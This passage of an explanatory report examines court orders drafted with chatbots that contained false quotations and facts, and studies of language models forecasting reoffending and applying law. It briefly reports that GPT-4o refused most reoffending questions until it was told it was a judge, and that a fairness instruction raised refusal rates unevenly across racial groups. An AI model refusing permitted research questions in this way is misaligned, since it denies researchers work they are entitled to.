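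Wingate (2025) explained in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and answer product, to compile public information from the docket for a first draft. As in New Jersey, an early draft went onto the docket without the usual review. Wingate wrote that "clerical" had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. That distinction is hard to accept here, because a judge deciding whether to block a statute reasons from its wording and the evidence, and the draft got both wrong.

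### What the Senate inquiry added

Opposing lawyers found the errors in both orders but did not learn the cause. News reports in the summer quoted an unnamed person who blamed AI for the New Jersey opinion, while AI use in the Mississippi case was only suspected. On 6 October Grassley asked both judges whether anyone in their chambers had used AI, whether they had typed in confidential material, what human checks had taken place, and what had caused each mistake. The judges confirmed the use of AI in both cases in replies dated 20 and 21 October, three months after the withdrawals. Both wrote that no confidential information had gone into the tools.

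The replies are less informative about how the chambers failed. They share several sentences almost word for word, including the account of the skipped review, so they are not fully independent. Neither judge went through the mistakes one by one, as Grassley had asked, or said whether he had read the draft before it went out. Because the usual reviews never took place, the two cases provide no evidence about whether those reviews would have caught the errors.

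Grassley made one error when he wrote that Neals's August opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote in the August opinion that refers to a preliminary draft issued inadvertently. The footnote does not mention false quotations or ChatGPT, so a reader of the final opinion would not learn why the court had replaced the draft.

Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft.

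The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* describes both orders as containing made-up citations, but Grassley's lists include no invented case. In New Jersey the cases were real and the quotations or outcomes were false, so a clerk who only confirmed that each case existed would have found nothing wrong. Printed copies of the cases would help reveal such errors if somebody read them against the draft. They would have done little in Mississippi, where the false material concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. Only a comparison with the case file would have caught those mistakes, and Wingate does not say whether the second clerk makes one. A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but the intern had broken the spoken ban without anyone noticing.

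Grassley welcomed the judges' candour but did not accept that staff were to blame. In a speech that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argued that lawyers cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and that judges should meet the same standard.

### A leftover sentence in Esquel

The Argentine robbery conviction already mentioned comes from Esquel, a town in Chubut province. In November 2023 somebody broke into a flat there and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri convicted a man of the robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

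The main evidence was a police officer's report on footage from nearby security cameras, and an expert's comparison of that footage with photographs of the defendant and his car. The defence had asked Richeri to reject both because it had seen no records of how the police copied the footage, and because the date on the expert's report differed from the examination date the defence had been given. Richeri dismissed these objections in part IV of his written judgment. A line just above that part translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

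The defence appealed against the handling of the evidence and the sentence but did not challenge the use of AI. The appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel noticed the line themselves while reading how Richeri had answered the objections. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), decided on 15 October, they annulled the conviction and the trial and ordered a new one before a different judge.

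Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, gave several reasons. Richeri had not disclosed that he used AI or what he had asked it, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. He had signed a judgment with part of the conversation still in it, which meant he had not supervised the output properly. That passage contained the names of people involved in the trial, which suggested he had not protected their data. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), adopted two months before the conviction, required supervision and confidentiality. The passage also settled whether the two most important pieces of evidence were valid, and she thought Richeri had probably delegated that decision. The province's criminal procedure code forbids such delegation.

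Judge Martín Zacchino found a factual mistake in the same passage. It said the camera footage had been played at the trial, but the prosecution had never played it.

The leftover line is strong evidence that Richeri used a chatbot for part IV, but it does not show which one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* names ChatGPT, but the appeal judges wrote that they did not know which assistant he used. The evidence that a chatbot made the decision is much weaker. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version, which Richeri may have written himself. He had also announced the guilty verdict in court, with a brief reference to both objections, before he produced the written reasons. He may have used a chatbot to polish his own text and then failed to read the result, or he may have decided on the verdict himself but let the chatbot supply the arguments.

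The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The judges agreed that the AI rules are binding but held that breaking them does not in itself invalidate a judgment. Annulment requires a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party, and the court found neither. It added that a judge's deliberation is secret, so a judge need not list the materials that went into it. A new panel must now decide the defendant's original appeal.

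This standard is difficult for a defendant to meet, because the best evidence of harm would be the chatbot conversation, which the judge does not have to produce. The appeal court's stricter approach depended on discovering the use of AI. Estefanía conceded that the court would never have discovered it without the leftover line, so the conviction would have stood if a judge had relied on a chatbot just as heavily but deleted that line.

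The appeal court had also asked the highest court, which supervises the province's judges, to investigate Richeri's conduct. Giammalva Bonfigli notes that this referral still stood after the reversal, and the AI Incident Database reports that the highest court opened an ethics investigation. Richeri was still a judge in September 2026, when he sentenced a man in another criminal case (Guajardo, 2026, *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso*).

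### False citations that come from a party

A judge can also sign an order containing false citations when no one in chambers has used a chatbot. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce. The husband's lawyer opposed this in a filing that cited nonexistent cases, and the trial judge denied her request in an order that relied on two of them. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. American judges often ask one side to draft an order for them to sign, which saves time but leaves only the judge to catch the lawyer's mistakes before they become part of a court order.

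The wife raised the two cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were to cases that were invented or did not support the point. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the trial court's order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected generative AI but made no finding about how the false cases got into the order, so AI use remains unconfirmed.

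Neals's ban would not have prevented this, because it applies only to his own staff. The judge or a clerk has to look up what the parties cite, even when the other side has not objected. Judge Wilner did so in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. techyes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research* reports that a lawyer for the plaintiff used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline to a second law firm, K&L Gates, which put the research into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked it. Wilner found that at least two of the authorities did not exist, and when he asked about them, the firm sent a revised brief containing considerably more made-up material. He wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

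### Cases that remain suspicions

Other reports infer AI use from the text itself. In Colombia, a defence lawyer found a draft judgment in the court's digital file that convicted the defendant of sexual offences against a child and imposed 18 years in prison, although the trial had not finished. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, the draft showed signs of AI, and the Supreme Court intervened to protect the defendant's right to an impartial trial. The main problem is that a finished conviction in the file suggests the court had made up its mind before hearing the closing arguments, whether AI or a human clerk wrote it.

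*A federal court opinion that was about half AI-composed* (Golub, May 2026) estimates the share of machine-written text in an opinion by a magistrate judge in eastern Oklahoma. The estimate comes from an outsider, not from the judge. Even if correct, it does not show that the opinion contained errors or that the judge failed to check it. Polished human prose and edited chatbot prose can look much alike, so a judgment's style is poor evidence of how the judge reached it.

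### Why the known cases give no error rate

Nearly all these cases became known through a fault that a reader could see:

| Case | Evidence of AI use | What gave it away | Who noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix, New Jersey | Judge's admission | False quotations and case outcomes | Defendants' lawyers | Opinion withdrawn; same result in the new one |
| School law, Mississippi | Judge's admission | Wrong parties, misquoted statute, declarations by strangers to the case | State's lawyers | Order replaced |
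| Robbery, Esquel | Leftover line in the judgment | The same line | Appeal judges | Conviction annulled, then annulment reversed |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia | Suspicion only | Nonexistent cases | Wife, on appeal | Order cancelled, lawyer fined |
| Child abuse trial, Colombia | Suspicion only | Draft conviction on file too early | Defence | Supreme Court intervened |

Calculating an error rate requires the number of orders that courts prepared with chatbots and the number of those that contained errors. Even the first number is rarely published. One exception is the Argentine province of Río Negro, next to Chubut. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that the province's administrative courts prepared 3,461 of 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. This count does not show how many of the assisted rulings were wrong,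 and it covers administrative disputes rather than criminal cases.

Lists of known errors include only those that somebody caught. Giammalva Bonfigli cites one such list, a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin with more than 850 cases of AI-fabricated citations in courts around the world. In the United States, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it does not systematically track, at the national level, what judges do when they suspect AI in court filings. That statement covers only filings, although The Volokh Conspiracy took it to mean that the office keeps no count of judges' withdrawn opinions. The office gave no figures for judges' own orders either.

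The number of known errors can be far below the true number. Suppose court staff draft 10,000 orders with a chatbot. A false quotation appears in 100 of them, and the parties catch 40. In another 300, the chatbot's summary of the evidence leaves out something important, and nobody notices. The known error rate is 0.4% (40 orders), while the true rate is 4% (400 orders). If lawyers then become more careful and catch 80 of the false quotations, the known rate doubles even though the orders are no worse.

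How many errors people catch also depends on who checks the orders. A commercial law firm represented CorMedix's side, and the attorney general represented the defendants in Mississippi. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check every decision that goes against them, since this costs less than an appeal. That is sensible for people with lawyers, but many defendants at bail hearings have none, and an order that gives few reasons contains little to check.

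### Influence that leaves no trace

A one-sided summary is harder to detect than a false citation, which lawyers can look up, because it may contain no false statement. Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot to summarise a defendant's file before a bail hearing. The summary mentions two missed court dates but leaves out a letter confirming that the defendant was in hospital on one of them. The judge reads the summary, considers the defendant unreliable and orders detention. A second clerk who checks each sentence of the order will approve it, because every sentence is accurate.

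Wingate's clerk used Perplexity for a similar purpose, to summarize the docket. The state's lawyers noticed the errors because the draft mentioned people who were not involved in the case. If the tool had instead left out a real declaration, the lawyers might have noticed its absence from the order, but they would probably have assumed that the judge had read it and found it unconvincing.

A suggestion about the outcome is even harder to detect. If a chatbot adds that courts usually detain people with that kind of record, the judge may give the remark some weight and then write reasons based entirely on the file. An appeal court that reviews only those reasons cannot tell whether, without the remark, the judge would have found equally good reasons for release.

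Human assistants can slant a summary too. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that clerks routinely draft judgments, that some judges sign them unread, and that nobody seriously claims this breaches the right to be tried by a lawful judge. He considers several differences between clerks and chatbots, such as a clerk's knowledge of the file and exposure to discipline, and finds none decisive alone. For him, the deciding factor is whether anyone can verify that the judge critically examined the draft.

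Comparing a chatbot to a clerk is fair for a single order, but less so for a whole court system. A clerk's blind spots affect one judge's cases, and that judge may learn what they are. If hundreds of judges use a chatbot that tends to leave out a certain kind of evidence, the same omission can recur in all their courts, and no individual judge will see enough cases to notice the pattern. To find it, researchers would have to give the chatbot files whose important facts they already know and count how often its summaries leave each one out.

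## How language models perform at predicting reoffending and applying law

Researchers can also test language models outside court by asking them questions with known answers. They compare a model's forecasts of reoffending with later arrests, and they test how it applies law using invented disputes whose correct answers they settled beforehand. Language models have done much better at applying law than at predicting reoffending.

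### Forecasts for 1,000 Broward County defendants

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison with a risk instrument. It used 1,000 defendants from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had already recruited people online to judge short descriptions of these defendants, with 20 people for each description. Mallari and colleagues gave the same descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, a smaller model. Each description gave the defendant's age, sex, charge, number of earlier convictions and juvenile record. The models had to answer yes or no to whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. A COMPAS score of 5 or more counted as a yes, as did a majority yes vote among the lay people.

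On average, the models' accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's, and none was more accurate than the lay people. Matching COMPAS is a low standard, since ProPublica's counts imply that it was right about 65% of the time. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), a study of simulated courtroom debates between language models, cites research in which a simple formula using two facts about each defendant was as accurate as COMPAS. In this sample, 47.6% of defendants had a new arrest, so predicting no new arrest for every defendant would have been right 52.4% of the time.

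All three models predicted a higher reoffending rate than the actual 47.6%, while COMPAS and the lay people came close to it. The models predicted reoffending almost 50% more often for Black defendants than for white or Hispanic ones. Compared with each group's actual rate, however, they overestimated most for Hispanic defendants and least for Black defendants. The overestimate is probably larger than it looks, because the sample comes from ProPublica's two-year file, which contains too many reoffenders.

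One of the published answers suggests why models might overestimate reoffending. Mistral NeMo predicted that a 61-year-old with 20 earlier convictions, now charged with driving on a suspended licence, would reoffend, and cited a rearrest rate of 68.9% within three years among people released from prison in 2005. People leaving prison are a riskier group than people recently arrested in one county. If models often use rates from the groups that criminologists write about most, they will tend to overestimate reoffending, but a single answer can't establish how often they use such rates.

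The models, the lay people and COMPAS were similarly accurate, but the models agreed with the lay people on 83% to 87% of defendants and with COMPAS on only 60% to 67%. Suppose a model and COMPAS each predict correctly for 650 of the 1,000 defendants and agree on 640. Exactly one of them is right in each of the 360 disagreements, so each is right in 180. A court that replaced COMPAS with the model would get just as many wrong forecasts, but the forecast would change for more than a third of defendants.

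### How small changes altered the forecasts

When Mallari and colleagues then gave the models the defendant's race, accuracy usually rose, and the best models came close to COMPAS only with this information. But the effect varied by model and group. GPT-4o became more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black ones, while Mistral NeMo became less accurate for Hispanic defendants. In one published answer, GPT-4o wrote that the defendant's race "may also be a factor to consider", a reason that a judge could hardly give in a detention order.

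Adding a photograph also changed the forecasts. The photos came from a research database and showed other people of the same race, sex and age group as the defendants, so they added no useful information. The models generally predicted less reoffending and became more accurate, except for Black defendants. A blank placeholder image had much the same effect, and Mallari and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an image affects the models. However, only the runs with images included an instruction telling the model that it was a judge, which the researchers added because GPT-4o otherwise refused to answer most of the time. That instruction may have caused some or all of the change.

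The models improved most when they also received the COMPAS score, which raised their accuracy and brought the share of defendants they expected to reoffend below the actual rate. With the score, they outperformed the lay people for white and Hispanic defendants. A judge might do something similar by pasting a risk report into a chatbot. But a court that already has the score needs to know whether the chatbot improves on it, which a comparison with lay people doesn't show.

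Finally, the researchers told the models that it was illegal to consider race, sex, age or other protected characteristics. Anthropic researchers had devised this instruction and found that it reduced discrimination in a Claude model. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Llama answered yes far less often, and its accuracy fell in almost every setting. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black and Hispanic ones. The instruction also made the models refuse to answer more often, and high refusal rates were more frequent for Black and Hispanic defendants. A judge who adds this instruction to a prompt therefore can't assume that it will make the prediction fairer.

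### What newer studies add

These three models date from 2024, and they were asked for a yes or no without the long reasoning that many current models do first. Today's models might forecast better. But *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), which reviewed earlier research in November 2026, still cited the comparison by Mallari and colleagues for reoffending. The more recent studies address narrower questions.

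*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve predictions of reoffending among defendants assigned to different judges. The model's predictions added nothing to what the recorded facts about the defendants already explained. This was a hard test for any method, because the recorded facts were poor predictors, and even criminal history did not help in that sample.

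*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers used a language model to turn written exchanges between inmates of a low-security facility into numerical measures, which helped a statistical model fitted to known outcomes predict who would reoffend. This is closer to building a risk instrument with a new kind of input than to asking a chatbot who will reoffend.

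Court staff might also ask a chatbot to write the program for a local risk instrument. Zhang and Coston tested a similar use with 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In these fields, as in bail, earlier decisions affect the recorded outcomes. For example, a defendant who stays in jail can't miss court, and a program that treats that record as a success will rate similar people as safe to release. Under certain assumptions, the remedy is to train the program only on people who did not receive the intervention, which for bail means released defendants.

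Without guidance, the first six models tested never handled the problem correctly in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare answers, 2% of healthcare answers and 78% of employment answers. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not handle it adequately. When the request specified the goal, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of the programs were correct. Current models can thus write a sound program for someone who knows what to ask for, but a court clerk may not know this.

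When a defendant is detained before trial, nobody can observe whether they would have appeared in court, and even an expert can't fully solve this problem. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several ways of treating such cases. The choice between them affected the results at least as much as the choice of model, and each relied on assumptions that nobody can verify.

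### Whether a stated percentage can be trusted

A judge is likely to ask for a percentage rather than a yes or no, and a percentage is useful only if it is calibrated. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested the calibration of 17 models in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. They turned US census records into short descriptions and asked the models about facts the descriptions left out, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with identical descriptions can have different incomes, so a good answer must express uncertainty.

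Cruz and colleagues obtained the probabilities in two ways. In the first, the model chose between two answers labelled A and B, and the researchers read off the probability it assigned to each letter. These probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, were overconfident. In the second, the researchers asked the model for a probability in words, as a judge would. This greatly improved the calibration of the instruction-trained models but slightly worsened their ranking.

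Their main measure of calibration sorts the predictions into ten bands, finds the gap between the predicted and actual number of outcomes in each band, adds up the gaps and divides by the number of people. Suppose a chatbot predicts a 90% risk of missing court for 100 defendants and a 10% risk for another 100. If 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second miss court, the gaps are 30 and 20, and the calibration error is 50 divided by 200, or 25 percentage points. The chatbot's AUC is 0.65, about the same as the Public Safety Assessment's in Kentucky. A study that reported only the AUC would make the chatbot and the Assessment look equally good, even though a judge who believed the chatbot's 90% would overestimate the risk by 30 percentage points.

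Good calibration on census questions would not carry over to bail, because the correct percentage depends on the place. People with the same Public Safety Assessment score miss court dates at widely different rates in different places, and a chatbot without the local rate has no sound way to guess it. Cruz and colleagues told the models which population each person came from, since one set of scores generally can't be calibrated for two different populations. A judge could similarly name the county, but the model may have no data on how often people there miss court.

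### Bail decisions from text and photographs

Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, tested four small, openly available models that accept images and text. They took 3,316 bail cases from Indian courts, translated the facts into English and removed sentences that might reveal the decision. They paired each case with photographs of unrelated prisoners from Illinois and asked the models whether to grant bail.

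Three of the four models agreed with the Indian judges in 42%, 47% and 48% of cases, and the fourth, InternVL3.5, agreed in 58%. The published error rates imply that the judges granted bail in about 63% of cases, so a program that always granted bail would have agreed with them more often than any of the models did. When the models wrongly denied bail, their stated confidence was high about 68% of the time on average, so it would be a poor guide for a judge deciding which answers to check.

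The study counts a model's denial of bail as "wrong" simply because a judge had granted bail. It doesn't show whether the defendants later came to court, so it measures how well models imitate judges rather than how well they predict risk. It is also weak evidence about leading chatbots, which use much larger models.

The models' accuracy rose by 4 to 16 percentage points when the researchers added three similar past cases to each question. Further training on earlier cases, combined with past cases matched by type of offence, raised it to between 68% and 76%. A judge who opens an ordinary chatbot gets a model without this court-specific data.

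### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

The best evidence on how language models apply law comes from two experiments that other researchers first ran on US federal judges. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, repeated both with language models. In the first, which they describe in *Judge AI* (2026), a military leader appeals his conviction for helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal question is whether the prosecution must prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

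The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's attitude. The precedent supported either the conviction or its reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the court and showed no remorse. Only the precedent was meant to be legally relevant. Thirty-one judges and 91 law students each decided one of the four versions, and GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

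The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported the conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supported reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant and did not follow the precedent. GPT-4o responded to the precedent and treated the two defendants only slightly differently, a difference that could be due to chance. But it upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased towards upholding decisions, since most real appeals fail. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. GPT-4o followed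 the law more closely than the judges but less closely than the students.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. Telling it that real judges consider sympathy did not make it favour the sympathetic defendant. When they told it to adopt various legal philosophies, including ones that allow judges to look beyond the rules, it still upheld his conviction every time. Sympathy had a measurable effect only when they asked GPT-4o to assess the ruling as a legal scholar. They say this made it more like a human judge, but they also describe it as harder on the sympathetic defendant, whom the judges had favoured.

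Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests with other models and settings, and in 12 of them the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The models were less consistently indifferent to sympathy. Of the eight tests in which the model could read every document in full, four showed a sympathy effect, one of them in the reverse direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathy cues because it had received summaries of the longest documents, but they also explain that the cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' arguments, which it had received in full.

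### GPT-5 and the car accident

In the second experiment in Posner and Saran (2026), *Silicon Formalism*, the judge must decide which state's law applies to a car accident. A badly injured passenger sues her friend, the driver. Kansas law limits her compensation for pain and similar harm to $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000.

Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that favours the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people lived. The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and which person deserved more sympathy, which made eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges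 had given it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

The large gap partly reflects how the experiment defines a correct answer. Under Wyoming's firm rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard permits only one answer, so some judges counted as wrong may have reached a defensible view. Others made plain mistakes, such as relying on where the parties lived at the time of the trial instead of the accident. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

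### Whether strict rule-following is a merit

Posner and Saran call the models' approach formalism, meaning that a judge applies the legal rules whatever the result. Its defenders value it because litigants can predict the outcome and people with the same legal claim get the same treatment. Legal realists reply that judges also consider fairness and policy, and sometimes should. In the car accident experiment, 31% of the judges applied the Kansas limit, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a seriously injured woman most of her compensation. They argue that such discretion can prevent absurd results and help keep public confidence in the courts.

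They also use the war crimes appeal to argue that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because experience may make judges better at most of their work without making a defendant's remorse relevant to what the prosecution must prove. A stronger objection is that neither experiment includes a case in which everyone agrees that strictly applying the rule would be wrong, so the results can't show whether a model would identify when a judge ought to depart from the rule.

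The federal bail statute requires judges to consider family ties, employment and length of residence, the kinds of details the car accident experiment used to create sympathy. A model that treated them as irrelevant at a federal bail hearing would be misapplying the statute.

### Why success at law does not validate forecasts

GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 90% of runs when Posner and Saran tested it on the car accident case, but it was no better than lay people at predicting who would reoffend. The documents in the legal task contained everything needed for the answer, so a model that read them carefully and reasoned well could be right every time, as GPT-5 was. The answer in the forecasting task depended on what the defendant did over the next two years, which no document could contain.

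Better reasoning may therefore help much less with forecasts than with law. Two defendants with the same age, charge and record may behave differently after release, and no reasoning from those three facts alone can distinguish them. A formula with two inputs matches COMPAS, which suggests that the usual records contain limited useful information. A model that read a much fuller file might find more, but confirming this would require comparing its predictions with outcomes.

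Posner and Saran draw a similar contrast with a 2018 study of New York bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and others. Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a model on past cases to predict missed court dates. They estimated that using the model could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. That estimate applies to a system built for one fixed task, not to a chatbot.

### Whether the same question gets the same answer

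Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes appeal with GPT-4o, using the same 100 random seeds, which are numbers that should make the model repeat its random choices. The decision changed in 24 of the 100 runs, although the overall pattern stayed the same. Given how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction in each version of the case, about 20% of decisions would have differed between two unrelated sets of runs, so reusing the seeds seems to have added no stability. A single answer is therefore a poor basis for deciding someone's appeal, even though an average over 100 runs can be dependable for a researcher.

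GPT-5's 200 identical successes show that a model can be very consistent when the answer is clear, but consistency can vary greatly with the question. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta how divorcing parents should share the care of their children under Czech law. They repeated each version of the question 20 times. When the father had repeatedly hurt the children, every usable answer from GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave him no time with them. When the mother had repeatedly hurt the father, the model gave her an average of 22% of the time with the children, but its answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Between 9% and 20% of each model's answers were unusable.

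Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked three leading models which side should win invented legal disputes. Even with randomness set to its minimum, some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions.

### New versions and familiar test cases

A court that tested one version of a model could not rely on the result for the next version. In the car accident case, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 90% of the time, but GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about a year later, did so only 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. Newer models were usually better, and GPT-5 made no mistakes.

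Individual forecasts can change even when overall accuracy stays the same. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a risk instrument that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It starts from the premise that many equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions. If a company replaced one such model with another, a validation study might show no change while some defendants moved from low risk to high. Forecasts also take a long time to check, and by the end of a two-year follow-up of a chatbot's predictions, the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

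Researchers can get results sooner by running each new version of a model on old cases whose outcomes they know, but the model may have been trained on those cases or on research about them. ProPublica published its Broward County data in 2016, and many papers have analysed it since. Accuracy of around 65% suggests that the 2024 models had not memorised each defendant's outcome, but they may have learned from published analyses which facts predict rearrest in that data. They could then predict rearrest better in Broward County than in a county that nobody has studied.

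Posner and Saran checked for this problem in both of their experiments. They gave each model the case materials and asked which academic paper had used them. Neither model could identify the paper, and GPT-5 sometimes confidently and wrongly attributed the materials to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Knowledge of a 2019 court decision that struck down the Kansas limit on compensation might also have affected GPT-5's answers, so they tested whether it could continue the text of that decision, and it could not. These checks make simple copying unlikely, but a model can learn from a text without being able to name or recite it. A safer test would use unpublished local cases that ended after the model's training, and a court would have to repeat it with newer cases each time the model changed.

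## How judges respond to machine advice

Even a well-tested forecast affects a defendant only through the judge's decision. Researchers have studied judges' responses to risk scores in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin, and in experiments with invented cases. There is much less evidence on how judges respond to chatbots.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and selective reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A judge can also rely on advice selectively, following the same advice for some defendants but not others for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

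The rate at which judges agree with a tool doesn't reveal any of these problems, because a judge may have reached the same decision without it. A better test gives the same cases to judges with and without the advice, and looks separately at the cases in which the advice was wrong. Suppose a tool gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases:

| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
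|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without the advice | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Correct decisions with the advice | 70 | 6 | 76 |

The advice improved the total by four cases. But when the advice was wrong, judges who saw it made six more errors than judges who did not, which is over-reliance. They also rejected correct advice ten times, which is under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers measure only whether people with AI do better overall than people alone. Here, that measure would use only the last column, which shows neither problem.

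Researchers look for selective reliance by comparing how often judges override the tool for defendants who have the same score but belong to different groups. A gap is evidence of selective reliance but not proof, since the judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out.

These tests are difficult to run in a real court because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. The field studies get around this problem in different ways, and only one is a randomised trial.

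### Kentucky judges and the 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, but a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases to see what changed. Judges set bail quite differently after the law, but pretrial release increased only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

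The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal policy group, reports that release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool. The group also reports that the median judge released only 37% of these defendants without requiring money, and that judges varied widely. Two defendants with the same score could therefore get quite different decisions depending on the judge.

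These figures show that judges often departed from the recommendations, but not that they were wrong to do so. Releasing more people led to more missed court dates, and a judge who considers missed dates very harmful could reasonably release fewer people than recommended.

Albright, an economist, examined why recommendations affect judges. In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants below a certain risk cutoff. Albright compared how bail changed below and above the cutoff, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. Judges became more lenient with the lower-risk defendants. They could already see risk information, so better forecasts do not seem to explain the change. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, because if a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out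 that the official advice was to release.

Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. If judges overrode the recommendation for 40 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants with identical scores, ten more Black defendants would face money bail, even though the tool made the same recommendation for everyone. A fairness audit of the scores would miss this disparity because it arises from how judges respond to the recommendations.

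### Virginia judges and young defendants

Virginia introduced a risk instrument for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges did use the scores. An earlier version of the study reports that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones. Over time, however, judges appeared to use the scores less.

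When judges departed from the risk score, they tended to be lenient with young defendants, although the young are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, and a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk. The leniency would be under-reliance on the score if sentences aimed only to prevent crime, but a score that measures only risk can't show whether it was a mistake.

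Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, that age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures in Virginia, while being Black predicted longer sentences. They suggest that judges may be biased against people outside their own group. Unrecorded differences between cases could also contribute, but harsher treatment of Black defendants, unlike the leniency judges showed the young, has no accepted legal reason.

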